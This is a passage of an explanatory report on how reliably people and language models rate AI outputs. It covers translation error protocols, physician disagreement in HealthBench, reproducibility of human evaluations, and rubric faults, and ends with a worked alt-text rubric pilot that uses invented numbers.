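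OpenAI also tested how similar its contractors' preferences were. It divided the contractors into five groups and trained models on the preferences of four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by contractors in the fifth group. They had therefore learned mostly what the contractors had in common, including any shared mistakes.

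### From preferences to written criteria

Since then, developers have supplemented human preferences with written criteria that a model applies. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic replaced human judgements of harmlessness with a model's judgements based on a list of principles. *Health-SCORE* (2026) groups thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations into 29 general ones, and uses them as rewards for training medical models.

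Two experts checked 500 of these groupings and reached a kappa of 0.9. This is much higher than the figures for preferences, but it measures agreement on whether a criterion belonged in a group, not on whether an answer satisfied the criterion.

In these systems, specialists write the criteria, and a model can apply them to any number of answers. Someone still has to check the model's scores against human ratings, so the reliability of those ratings matters.

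*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether AI assistants support their users' control over their own decisions. 468 crowd workers rated 900 answers, with about five ratings per answer. Agreement between one worker and the average of the others, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.32. Agreement between two individual workers would probably be lower, since an average is steadier than a single rating. OpenAI's o3 model agreed more closely with the workers' average, at 0.58. When the researchers looked at disagreements between the model and the workers, they tended to side with the model, and suggested that the workers might have lacked knowledge or time.

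### Marking errors in translations

Machine translation researchers have changed their rating formats several times. For years, raters at WMT, the field's main annual conference for comparing systems, gave each translation a single score from 0 to 100. Under two newer protocols, raters mark the errors first.

Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a rater marks each error and records its severity and type, such as mistranslation, grammar or terminology. A formula then adds up the penalties for these errors, so the rater doesn't give an overall score. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Markus Freitag and colleagues used a version in which the penalty is usually 5 points for a major error and 1 point for a minor one, but only 0.1 for minor punctuation errors.

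Suppose a system translating the instructions for a medicine turns "twice a week" into "twice a day" and drops a comma. An MQM rater would record a major mistranslation and a minor punctuation error, for a penalty of 5.1. Someone who could not read the original might give the translation 95 out of 100 because it reads well.

Freitag and colleagues had professional translators, who could see each whole document, apply MQM to English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations by the best systems from WMT's 2020 competition. The translators ranked the systems quite differently from WMT's crowd workers and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic metrics matched the translators' rankings better than the crowd workers did.

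The raters, the format and the available context all differed, so this comparison alone can't show which mattered. But the researchers also had professionals and crowd workers score translations on the same simple scale, and the professionals' ranking was closer to MQM's. This suggests that knowledge explains at least part of the difference.

MQM is slow, and raters must learn its catalogue of error types. Tom Kocmi and colleagues proposed a simpler protocol, ESA, in *Error Span Annotation* (2024). Raters highlight each error and mark it as minor or major, without choosing a type, then score the whole translation from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the two protocols on 12 systems and a human translation, and found that ESA was about as good as MQM, but faster and cheaper.

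An ESA rater still needs to understand both languages but doesn't have to know whether a wrong word is a mistranslation or a terminology error. Highlighting the errors also makes it harder to give a high score without reading closely. The drawback is that the final score depends partly on how strict the rater is. Two ESA raters can highlight the same words and give scores of 70 and 85, whereas two MQM raters who record the same errors always produce the same penalty.

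In its latest published human evaluation, from 2025, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) for two of the language pairs that people judged and Error Span Annotation (ESA) for the rest. Annotators using ESA don't have to learn MQM's catalogue of error types, but WMT still used professional annotators for both methods rather than going back to untrained crowds.

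### Physicians grading against physicians' criteria

Experts do the rating in some recent benchmarks, so lack of knowledge should be much less of a problem. OpenAI's HealthBench, released by Rahul Arora and colleagues in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for it. To check its automated grader, OpenAI also had physicians decide whether model answers met 34 shared criteria, such as whether an answer refers an emergency to a doctor.

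Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed 60,896 of the physicians' decisions from HealthBench, covering 29,511 cases (one answer judged on one criterion). The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Nearly all cases had exactly two physician graders, who agreed about 77% of the time. But they marked 77% of criteria as met, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance, and kappa across all the criteria together is roughly 0.36. When one physician judged that an answer did not meet a criterion, the other agreed only about half the time.

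HealthBench itself reports agreement between physicians of 55% to 75%, depending on the topic. This range is probably lower than 77% because it comes from a measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, so the many easy passes count for less. On that measure, the pooled figures above would give about 68%.

Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for very little of the variation in the verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variation to the physician and 15.8% to the criterion, which leaves 81.8% explained by neither. Correcting for strictness with a Rasch model would therefore achieve little here.

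They describe the remaining 81.8% as noise that depends on the case. This overstates the noise, because their model has no term for real differences in whether answers meet a criterion. The rate of disagreement implies that about 60 of the 82 percentage points come from physicians disagreeing about the same case.

The researchers then compared conversations according to the kind of uncertainty involved, which other physicians had classified beforehand.

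| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medical uncertainty that more information could not resolve | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed about twice as often when the user had left out relevant information, but no more often when medicine had no settled answer. For example, a user might ask whether a drug is safe without mentioning their age or whether they are pregnant. If the answer warns pregnant women to see a doctor but doesn't ask whether the user is pregnant, two physicians could reasonably disagree over whether that is enough.

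Criteria attached to incomplete conversations may have been harder to apply, which could explain part of the difference. The type of uncertainty also accounts for only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

The wording of the criteria explained even less. Criteria that called for a value judgement produced slightly more disagreement than factual ones, but the effect accounted for about 1% of the variation, and the length of the criteria had no significant effect. These results don't rule out that rewriting the criteria would help, because there were only 34, all from the same project, and every physician read the same version of each.

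Some physicians might also have graded the same case differently a second time. None graded a case twice, so the data can't show how often this would have happened. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had given a borderline diagnosis and repeated that diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Newer projects have used automated grading to apply physicians' criteria more widely. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to apply 41,180 HealthBench criteria to 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. The researchers checked the grader against 6,200 of the physicians' earlier decisions about other answers. This check shows how the grader compares with physicians in general, but not whether physicians would accept its grades of Google's summaries.

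*ClinConsensus* has 2,500 Chinese medical cases with exactly 30 criteria each. An answer that meets too few criteria gets no credit, and the researchers set the threshold at 10. If two graders disagree about a single criterion on an answer near the threshold, it could score zero with one grader and pass with the other. Under a plain sum, the same disagreement would matter much less.

### Professionals comparing finished work

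OpenAI also used experts for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on work from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals from each occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's and chose the better one or called a tie. They did not know who had produced which, though some could probably guess from the style. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

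Patwardhan and colleagues report 70.8% agreement between professionals, and 65.7% between professionals and an automated grader. These are not the shares of verdicts that matched. The researchers recorded each verdict H as 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the human's was better and 0.5 for a tie, and calculated the agreement between two professionals as:

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

If one professional prefers the model's work and another calls a tie, that counts as half an agreement. Someone who called every comparison a tie would therefore score at least 50% against any colleague. Professionals gave the same verdict in at most 70.8% of comparisons, and in fewer if there were many ties. The 70.8% figure is close to the 72.6% for OpenAI's contractors in 2022, but this doesn't show that the two groups are equally reliable.

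Agreement also depended on which model the professionals were judging, and was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to distinguish from a human's and usually lost. The best model in the study won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. As models approach the level of professionals, more comparisons will be close, so agreement will tend to fall even if the raters are just as careful.

The headline results are more reliable than a single verdict. OpenAI collected three pieces of work from each model for each of 220 tasks, and three professionals graded each piece, giving about 2,000 verdicts per model. The professionals considered style and layout along with correctness, and even that many verdicts would not cancel out any preference they shared for attractive formatting. A user who only cares whether the calculations are right would need a separate score for that.

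### Repeating published evaluations

High agreement among raters in one study doesn't guarantee that another team would get the same result. The ReproHum project tests this by having different laboratories repeat published human evaluations of language technology as closely as possible.

In *ReproHum #0033-05*, Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues (2025) repeated an evaluation of 300 computer-written definitions of scientific terms. Two raters decided whether each definition contained a factual error and, if so, rated its severity from 1 to 4. The instructions told them to search the internet when unsure. Examples included a definition of acanthoma, a benign growth, as a type of skin cancer, and a definition of "transformer" as a type of cheese.

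In the original study, the authors did the rating themselves. For the repeat, the researchers hired two doctoral students in psychology, and also gave the medical definitions to two medical students and the physics definitions to a physics student and a professional physicist.

| Raters | Definitions | Same answer on errors | Alpha, errors | Alpha, severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 300 | 80% | 0.59 | 0.55 |
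| Psychology students | 300 | 76% | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Medical students | 174 | 86% | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Physics raters | 42 | 98% | 0.79 | 0.37 |

(The third column follows from the shares of definitions that one or both raters marked as wrong.)

The psychology students agreed almost as often as the original authors did on whether there was an error, but hardly at all on how serious it was. The severity scale was little help because the researchers had defined only its ends, as lowest and highest. The original authors had no better wording to work from, but they knew what they had meant by it. All the raters in the repeat study later said they would have liked clearer examples of the levels.

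The pairs with relevant knowledge agreed more, as one would expect if knowledge helps. But the pairs rated different definitions, and Florescu and colleagues did not report how well the psychology students agreed on the same subsets. The physics result also depends heavily on single ratings. The two raters agreed that 39 of the 42 definitions were wrong and that 2 were right, and disagreed about one. If either rater had judged one of those 2 wrong, alpha would have fallen from 0.79 to 0.48.

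The repeat also changed the study's main conclusion. In the original, both raters found errors in 16% of the definitions from one system, 33% from the second and 67% from the third. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, which gave no clear reason to choose the first system. The psychology students might have been too harsh, or the original authors too lenient, in ways that varied by system, but there were no reference judgements to check this against.

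Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, examined three human evaluations, each of which had been repeated by two teams. In every case, one repeat closely matched the original and the other contradicted it. In one study, raters judged summaries of basketball games. Almost everyone ranked the summaries from a simple template last, but in one repeat they came first.

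The criteria in these studies look easy to understand. One was "Is the summary written in well-formed English?", and another required an explanation not to omit "any key points". The second leaves each rater to decide which points are key, but the first seems too clear for ambiguity to have reversed the rankings. The raters in that repeat may have been careless, or there may have been a mistake in the analysis.

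Huidrom and Belz had several groups of language models redo the ratings from studies whose repeats had contradicted each other. Each time, the models' ratings agreed with the original study and the repeat that matched it, so the researchers concluded that the other repeat was probably wrong. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, since models trained on similar text can share a mistake. One of the three comparisons also involved only three systems, too few for the correlation to mean much. The researchers deliberately chose studies with contradictory repeats, so the results don't show how often repeats fail in general.

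### Five levels and two levels

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, give a small example of how the number of score levels affects agreement. They asked Minerva-7B, an Italian language model, questions that took a falsehood for granted, such as who composed "Verdi's *Barber of Seville*", which is actually by Rossini. When the model accepted the falsehood, they altered its internal calculations to suppress the false name and had it answer again.

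Two people compared the old and new answers in 25 cases, without knowing whether the researchers had suppressed the false name or something irrelevant. They labelled each new answer corrected, partly corrected, unchanged or degraded, or marked the old answer as already correct.

| | Same label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Five labels | 68% | 0.54 |
| Corrected or not | 84% | 0.68 |

One passage in the paper gives the five-label kappa as 0.45 instead of 0.54, which is probably a typing error. 0.54 is almost certainly right, because it appears in several other places and is the kappa that 68% agreement produces if both raters used the labels about as often as they appear in the final results.

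Davide and Collovà merged the other four labels into "not corrected" and recalculated agreement, without asking the raters a separate yes/no question. Merging labels can never reduce raw agreement, because raters who chose the same label still match afterwards. The raters had disagreed on 8 of the 25 answers, and merging removed 4 of those disagreements. The other 4 were about whether the model had corrected its answer at all, which the study needed to settle.

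The result therefore shows that the finer distinctions, such as "partly corrected" against "unchanged", were too unreliable to use, not that people would do better with a yes/no form. The researchers based their conclusions on the simpler distinction. Even the 84% is uncertain because it is based on 25 answers, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 65% and 94%.

Davide and Collovà attribute the disagreements to the rubric rather than the raters. Two raters are too few to establish this, but one label had clearly caused trouble. The label for answers that were correct from the start was originally "no regression", which can also mean that the new answer is no worse than the old one. The researchers renamed it "already correct". They also wrote three rules for settling the remaining disagreements, but reported the agreement from before they applied the rules, since agreement after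 a discussion would be weak evidence about the rubric.

An earlier round used a language model in place of one of the raters. It and the human rater agreed more than the raters in the later round on whether the model being rated had corrected the answer (a kappa of 0.76), but less on the five labels (0.42). The language model used only three of the labels. The same 11 answers counted as corrected in both rounds.

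### Contractors who could not skip questions

A company that needs a constant supply of ratings may not be able to use only raters who know the subject, as researchers can in a study. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had changed the rules for contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm, who rated answers from its AI model, Gemini, on qualities such as truthfulness. The contractors could previously skip a question if they lacked the expertise to rate it, for example in coding or mathematics.

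According to internal messages that TechCrunch saw, new rules told contractors not to skip questions outside their expertise. They were to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the field. They could still skip a question if part of it was missing or if it contained harmful material that required special consent. One contractor asked whether the point of skipping had been to pass the question to someone better qualified.

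Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but help it measure, in aggregate, how well its systems work. The first point is fair, since someone who knows no cardiology can still tell whether an answer about the heart is well organised. But they can't tell whether it is true, and good organisation may make them more inclined to believe it, as fluency apparently did for the therapists who rated session notes.

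Aggregating the ratings would not correct raters' shared tendency to trust confident answers, so Google could overestimate its model's accuracy, especially on specialist questions. The notes could prevent this if someone used them to exclude those ratings from the truthfulness score or to send the answers to a specialist. The report did not establish what Google did with the notes.

In September 2025, The Guardian interviewed GlobalLogic raters who described similar problems. One rater, who was not an expert on the subject, had to enter information about chemotherapy for bladder cancer and worried that a patient might rely on it. Raters also said that their time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to as little as 15, which would leave little time to look up an unfamiliar subject. Google again said that the ratings were one of many measurements it combined and did not directly affect its models.

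Some GlobalLogic raters had to meet and reach a consensus when their scores differed. One said the more domineering rater would bully the other into changing their answer. If GlobalLogic recorded only the consensus scores, the raters would appear to agree almost perfectly, and nobody could tell from the data which questions they had been unable to judge.

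## Checking and revising a rubric before use

An organisation can find some faults in a rubric by reading it carefully before anyone uses it. Other faults appear only when newcomers try to apply it, so reading it can't replace a trial with the kind of people who will do the rating.

### Faults in the text

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists faults to look for in rubrics for grading AI models' answers to particular requests. The list is called RIFT, short for "rubric failure taxonomy". An earlier version of the paper, under another title, listed eight faults in three groups and drew on 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics. The failing examples in the table are shortened from the paper.

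| Group | Fault | A rubric that has it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Subjective | 10 points if a summary is "clear and sufficiently detailed" |
| Reliability | Non-atomic | 10 points if a summary is clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging |
| Reliability | Ungrounded | 10 points if the totals of 30 invoices are correct, with no list of the right totals |
| Content validity | Misaligned or rigid | 5 points if a haiku has at least five academic citations |
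| Content validity | Missing criteria | Points for an email's tone and grammar, but none for the length and subject line that the user asked for |
| Consequential validity | Hackable | 5 points for ten advantages and 5 for ten disadvantages, relevant or not |
| Consequential validity | Low signal | 5 points if a database query is "helpful" and 5 for its tone |
| Consequential validity | Redundant | Separate points for clear writing, clarity of prose and being easy to understand |

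Reliability faults lead raters to give the same answer different scores. Content validity faults make a rubric measure the wrong thing or leave something out. With a consequential validity fault, every criterion may be clear and raters may agree, but the scores still don't separate good answers from bad ones. Clear wording isn't enough for reliability either. In the invoice example, everyone understands "the totals are correct", but a rater who isn't given the correct totals has to add up 30 invoices.

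The current version of RIFT lists nine rubric faults. It separates "misaligned" from "rigid", drops "low signal" and adds "miscalibrated weighting". In the paper's example of miscalibrated weighting, a memo must recommend whether to freeze a project. The rubric gives 5 points each for the filename, an error figure and clear headings, but only 1 for the recommendation, so a memo that recommends nothing can score 15 out of 16.

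To look for this fault in real rubrics, Aich and colleagues used a measure that C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975. A panel of N judges says whether each criterion is essential, and if n of them say yes, the criterion's content validity ratio is:

ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

If four of five judges call a criterion essential, its ratio is 0.6. In 10 of the 48 expert-written rubrics that could be scored this way, the heavier weights tended to go to criteria that fewer judges called essential. But the five judges were characters played by GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, so the result shows only that the model's ratings differed from the experts' weights. With five votes per criterion, some of the rankings would also be reversed by chance. The finding is a good reason to check the weights, but it doesn't establish that a fifth of expert rubrics are wrong.

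Language models cannot yet reliably identify these faults. Aich and colleagues introduced known faults into copies of 60 expert-written rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, correctly diagnosed 57% of the damaged and undamaged rubrics combined. It recognised only 18% of the undamaged ones as sound, and never identified the "ungrounded" fault in 60 attempts. A statistical classifier identified 75% of the faults, but it compared each damaged rubric with its original, which an organisation checking a new rubric doesn't have.

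RIFT also doesn't list unfamiliar terms as a fault. A specialist could check "equivalent purpose" against every fault on the list without noticing that newcomers will take it to mean "accurate description".

### How often published guidelines have faults

In *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024) list eight weaknesses in guidelines, including assumed knowledge, ambiguous definitions and unaddressed edge cases. They examined the instructions that researchers had given to human evaluators in papers at major language-technology conferences, and found at least one weakness in 77% of these guidelines. Only about 30% of the papers had published their guidelines, so the audit can't show how good the rest were.

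Researchers still don't usually publish the guidelines they give raters. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Researchers described the raters' expertise for 86.5% of the tasks, but released the guidelines for only 34.1% and reported on training for 18.7%. Papers that used people to evaluate models gave less detail than papers that used them to build datasets. A major set of conferences introduced a reporting checklist in 2022, but reporting did not clearly improve right away.

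An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted these figures from the papers. It matched a hand-checked sample about as closely as two people matched each other, but people often disagreed about whether a paper had made its guidelines available, so the 34.1% is approximate. It may also be too high for the field as a whole, because the search favoured papers that mention human annotation in their titles or abstracts.

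Without the guidelines, a reader who finds a surprising result can't check whether the wording caused it.

### Rules for writing criteria

A designer can prevent several of these faults by giving the rubric's writers rules to follow. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, did this for a test of AI models on legal and financial questions. Their 182 professionals wrote 1,100 questions and 19,356 criteria, between 10 and 30 for each question. The rules were:

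- A criterion must be correct and precise.
- No criterion may repeat another, and together they must cover everything in a perfect answer.
- Each criterion must test exactly one aspect of the answer.
- The answer must be yes or no, and most readers should agree on it.
- The criterion must contain all the information needed to score it.

The last rule is probably the most useful for non-experts. For example, one criterion requires an answer to define a bank's liquidity ratio correctly, and it includes the formula, which is high-quality liquid assets divided by 30-day stressed net cash outflows. A rater who knows no finance could compare the formula with the answer.

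The rule that each criterion should test one aspect is harder to follow. Another criterion gives 10 points only if an answer states all four steps of a procedure, so an answer with three steps gets the same score as one with none. The steps may be useless unless someone takes all four, but a rater can't tell that from the criterion.

To set a weight, the writer first chose one of six levels of importance and then a number within that level's range. Essential requirements were worth 8 to 10 points, important ones 4 to 7, and optional extras 1 to 3. Faults had negative weights on the same pattern. Akyürek and colleagues combined the weights as Rao and Callison-Burch describe. If a rubric has weights of +10, +7, +3 and −5, an answer that meets the first and third criteria but commits the fault scores (10 + 3 − 5) / 20, or 0.40.

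A second expert reviewed and edited each rubric, and software checked it against the rules. Finally, an expert who hadn't written the question marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", and agreed with 93.9% of them. This is a good result for single criteria but less impressive for whole rubrics, because if the disputed criteria were spread at random, about two-thirds of rubrics with 17 criteria would contain at least one.

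Approving a criterion is also easier than applying it. When two experts used the criteria to score AI models' answers to 101 of the questions, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.59. Asking specialists to approve a rubric can show whether its criteria are reasonable, but not whether specialists, let alone lay people, would apply them consistently.

### Rubrics for legal answers

The rule that a criterion should contain everything needed to score it is hard to follow when several answers are acceptable. In *SoK*, a review of how people and AI models grade written legal answers, Nagl (2026) explains that German examiners may not mark a defensible, well-argued solution wrong, or penalise an error again in later steps that follow from it. A checklist based on one model solution can break both rules. In RIFT's terms, criteria that break the first rule would be rigid, and those that break the second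 would be redundant.

A lay rater using such a checklist would struggle to notice this, because someone without legal training can't tell an unusual solution from a wrong one. The rubric's writer can list the alternative solutions they foresee and tell raters to send any others to a specialist. For automated grading, Nagl recommends crediting separate solution paths and flagging unforeseen ones, but found no study that tested an automated grader on defensible alternatives.

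A model solution without criteria does not make graders consistent. In a German study that Nagl describes, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 practice exams on an 18-point scale, using a model solution but no scheme for awarding points. The highest and lowest marks for an exam differed by 6.47 points on average. That gap grows with the number of graders. If the marks roughly followed a normal curve, two typical graders would have differed by about 2 points. According to Nagl, rubrics improve agreement most when they have separate criteria, are specific to the task, and come with examples or training.

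Since 2025, legal benchmarks and teaching tools have increasingly had an expert write the rubric and a language model apply it. Generated rubrics did poorly in RubricBench, which is some reason not to have a model write the rubric too, although those results came from ordinary requests, not law exams. In law, a specialist would particularly need to check whether a generated rubric had left out a defensible solution.

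A model might be more useful for editing rubrics. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that scores a draft rubric against a "rubric of rubrics" and suggests improvements. In an experiment with 36 people, it improved their rubrics more than simpler tools did. A language model judged the improvement, after its scores were checked against those of human experts. The experiment measured the quality of the rubrics' text, not whether lay raters could apply the rubrics more accurately.

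### A pilot of the alt-text criterion

Suppose the travel agency wants lay raters to apply WCAG's criterion on text alternatives. (All the numbers here are invented.) The agency's accessibility specialist selects 100 images, decides whether each one passes, and randomly divides them into two sets of 50, with 20 failing images in each. Three lay raters see each image in the first set on its page, with the alt text beside it, and judge it using the criterion's main sentence. The majority verdict counts.

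The raters reject 12 of the 20 defective images and 9 of the 30 sound ones, so H is 0.60 and F is 0.30. This gives a d' of about 0.8 and a c of about 0.1. The raters are neither very strict nor very lenient, but they can't distinguish good alt text from bad very well. Their accuracy is 66%, compared with the 60% they would get by passing every image.

The specialist then goes through the 17 errors with the raters and asks for their reasons.

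| Cause | Defects missed | Sound images failed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen feature | 3 | 0 | An ornament has no alt attribute, but the screen shows the same blank space as for an empty one |
| Unknown term | 4 | 2 | Raters pass a linked globe with the text "globe" and fail one with "International Travel" |
| Unclear threshold | 1 | 2 | Raters disagree about how much detail a chart needs |
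| Missing exception | 0 | 5 | Raters fail a decorative photograph because it has no description |

The unknown term caused errors in both directions, which no instruction to be stricter or more lenient would correct.

Research on inspection supports separating missing a defect from misjudging it, but the full list of four causes is a practical checklist that nobody appears to have validated. Raters may give the wrong reason for a mistake, so the specialist should compare their explanations with the rest of their scores. For example, a rater who really takes "equivalent purpose" to mean "accurate description" should have passed nearly every accurate description.

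### Rewriting the criterion

The agency first changes the screen so that it displays "no alt attribute" when there is none. It then replaces the criterion with questions that a newcomer can answer:

1. Does the screen say "no alt attribute"? If so, fail the image.
2. Is the image a link? If so, pass it if the text says where the link leads, and otherwise fail it.
3. Is the image only decoration, so that a visitor who never saw it would miss no information? If so, pass it if the text is empty, and otherwise fail it.
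4. For any other image, does the text tell visitors what the image is there to tell them? Pass it if so, and otherwise fail it.

The specialist checks these questions against WCAG and finds a mistake in the second one. Some links contain an icon and the words "International Travel". The icon's alt text can be empty because a screen reader will read out the words, but raters following the draft would fail the icon. In RIFT's terms, splitting the criterion has made it too rigid. The agency changes the question to ask whether the alt text or other words in the same link say where it leads. It also tells raters to send buttons, CAPTCHAs and tests to the specialist, because the questions don't cover them.

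The specialist adds one borderline example to show the line between passing and failing. The text "Bar chart: July had the most visitors" passes only if the page also has a table of the monthly figures, because the table gives blind readers the same information that sighted readers get from the chart. Raters can apply the same reason to maps and diagrams, which the example doesn't cover.

The evidence for these changes is uneven. Inspectors found more defects when visual aids showed them the relevant information, and workers who labelled pictures of dogs did better after seeing ambiguous examples. The evidence for splitting a criterion is mixed. In RAND's tests of automated graders, judging one checklist point at a time helped the weakest grader but slightly hurt GPT-4.1. The case for giving a reason with each example rests mostly on good practice.

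Splitting can also make raters stricter, as Balagopalan and colleagues found when they replaced a rule with factual questions, so the agency needs to check c as well as d' when it tests the new version.

### Testing the revision on new images

Three new raters, who haven't seen the old wording, use the revised questions on the second set of 50 images.

| | Pilot | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Defective images rejected | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
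| Sound images rejected | 9 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| d' | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Accuracy | 66% | 86% |
| Kappa with the specialist | 0.30 | 0.71 |

The new raters are much better at telling defective images from sound ones, and about as strict as the earlier raters. Both groups rejected 21 images, so the pass rate alone would not show the improvement.

The images must be new because the specialist wrote the revision to correct errors on the old ones. In the extreme case, the agency could have added 17 notes, each giving the right answer for one image. Raters would then have scored perfectly on the old set without learning anything they could use on other images. Some of the 17 errors may also have been lapses of attention, which would probably have disappeared on a second attempt even with the old wording.

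For the same reason, the agency should not keep trying new versions on the second set and choose the best. Suppose it tests five versions, each with a long-run accuracy of 80%. If their errors on the 50 images were independent, the best would score about 87% on average, purely by luck. After reading the 7 errors that remain, the specialist may well want to add another clarification, but the agency would need a third set of images to test it.

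The two sets also have to be comparable. If the second set contained no decorative photographs, accuracy would rise even with the old wording. The agency avoided most of this problem by selecting and scoring all 100 images before dividing them. The specialist must still review the reference judgements if a clarification changes what counts as a pass, as the one in the chart example might.

Fifty images are enough to show a large improvement but not to measure it precisely. A rough 95% interval for the gain in d' runs from 0.2 to 2.5, which accounts only for chance in the choice of images. The three new raters might simply be more careful than the first three. A better test would randomly split six new raters between the old and new wording and give them all the same images. This would require another 150 judgements.

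### Levels, splitting and the option not to judge

The agency could use a four-level scale to separate a text that misses the image's purpose from one that omits only a detail. But each of the three boundaries would need its own borderline examples, and enough pilot images near it to show whether raters can tell the two levels apart. In several earlier studies, raters could not use the finer distinctions consistently. Starting with two levels makes sense unless someone will act differently on a 2 than on a 1.

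Splitting a criterion into several questions also has drawbacks. If a verdict depends on four answers and a rater has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, all four will be right only 81% of the time. More questions also take longer to answer, and American nursing-home inspectors with too many rules forgot some of them. Splitting can't settle a case that specialists haven't decided, such as whether red tape counts as decoration on a white cane. An overall judgement is quicker and leaves room for unusual cases, but makes it harder to see why two raters disagreed.

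A "cannot judge" option lets raters avoid guessing. Suppose raters make 140 errors on 1,000 images. If they instead mark 100 of those images "cannot judge", and would have got half of them wrong, 90 errors remain among the other 900. The error rate falls from 14% to 10%, and the specialist has 100 images to score.

The option only helps when raters know they are unsure, so it won't catch a term they have misread. Raters might also use it to avoid difficult work, so the agency should check whether they choose it for images that their colleagues judge correctly. The agency must keep these answers out of the pass rate until the specialist has decided. The experience of Google's contractors, who had to rate subjects they didn't know, shows why the option is worth having, but the evidence for it comes more from practice than from experiments.

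### When to send a case to a specialist

The agency can send the specialist any image that a rater can't judge, that two raters disagree on, or whose type the rubric doesn't cover. Disagreements will add the most to the specialist's workload. If two raters are each wrong about 14% of images and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 24% of images, which the specialist would then score. They will make the same mistake on 2%, and those errors would remain.

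Errors that the raters share would still go undetected, so the specialist should also score a small random sample of the images on which raters agreed. The sample should be larger when a missed defect would do more harm.

The specialist should score these images without seeing the raters' verdicts. Nagl cites evidence that graders are drawn towards a mark they have already seen. Independent scoring is also common in high-stakes examinations, where two people mark the same work and another settles any differences.

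### Recording clarifications

Raters will keep finding cases that the rubric doesn't settle. People who write criteria also tend to change their minds. Bai and colleagues cite research in which evaluators added, split and revised criteria as they saw more work. If the agency lets the wording change informally, two images with the same fault may get different scores because raters judged them in different months.

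Each version of the rubric therefore needs a number and a date, and each score should record the version that the rater used. For every clarification, the agency can write down:

- the image that prompted it
- the decision and the reason for it
- who made the decision
- which kinds of image it affects

The agency can use the last entry to identify which old scores to check. If a clarification concerns charts, the agency can find the charts already scored and have them rescored. Nagl proposes something similar for German law exams, where examiners must apply the same standards to every script. Each task would have one versioned rubric, and the examiner would apply any correction to every script. Nobody has yet tested how well this works.

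If a change affects most images, rescoring them all may take too much work. The agency can instead have raters score a sample of old images under the new version. Suppose the pass rate rises from 70% to 76% in the month version 2 is introduced. Raters apply version 2 to 200 images from the month before, and their pass rate rises from 70% to 74%. About 4 of the 6 points therefore come from the new wording, and only the other 2 may reflect improvement in the website.

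This comparison works only if the raters are as strict as they were before. Examination boards check for changes in strictness by hiding scripts with known scores among the ordinary ones, and the agency could do the same with images. It would have to update the known scores whenever a clarification changed the correct score, or it would count raters as wrong for following the revised rubric.

Releasing clarifications in batches, perhaps once a month, reduces the number of versions to compare. But raters will keep making known mistakes until the next batch, so the agency should issue serious corrections immediately. The supervisor can keep the full record, since raters need only the current questions and a few examples. A clarification that duplicates an existing one should replace it so that the rubric does not keep getting longer.
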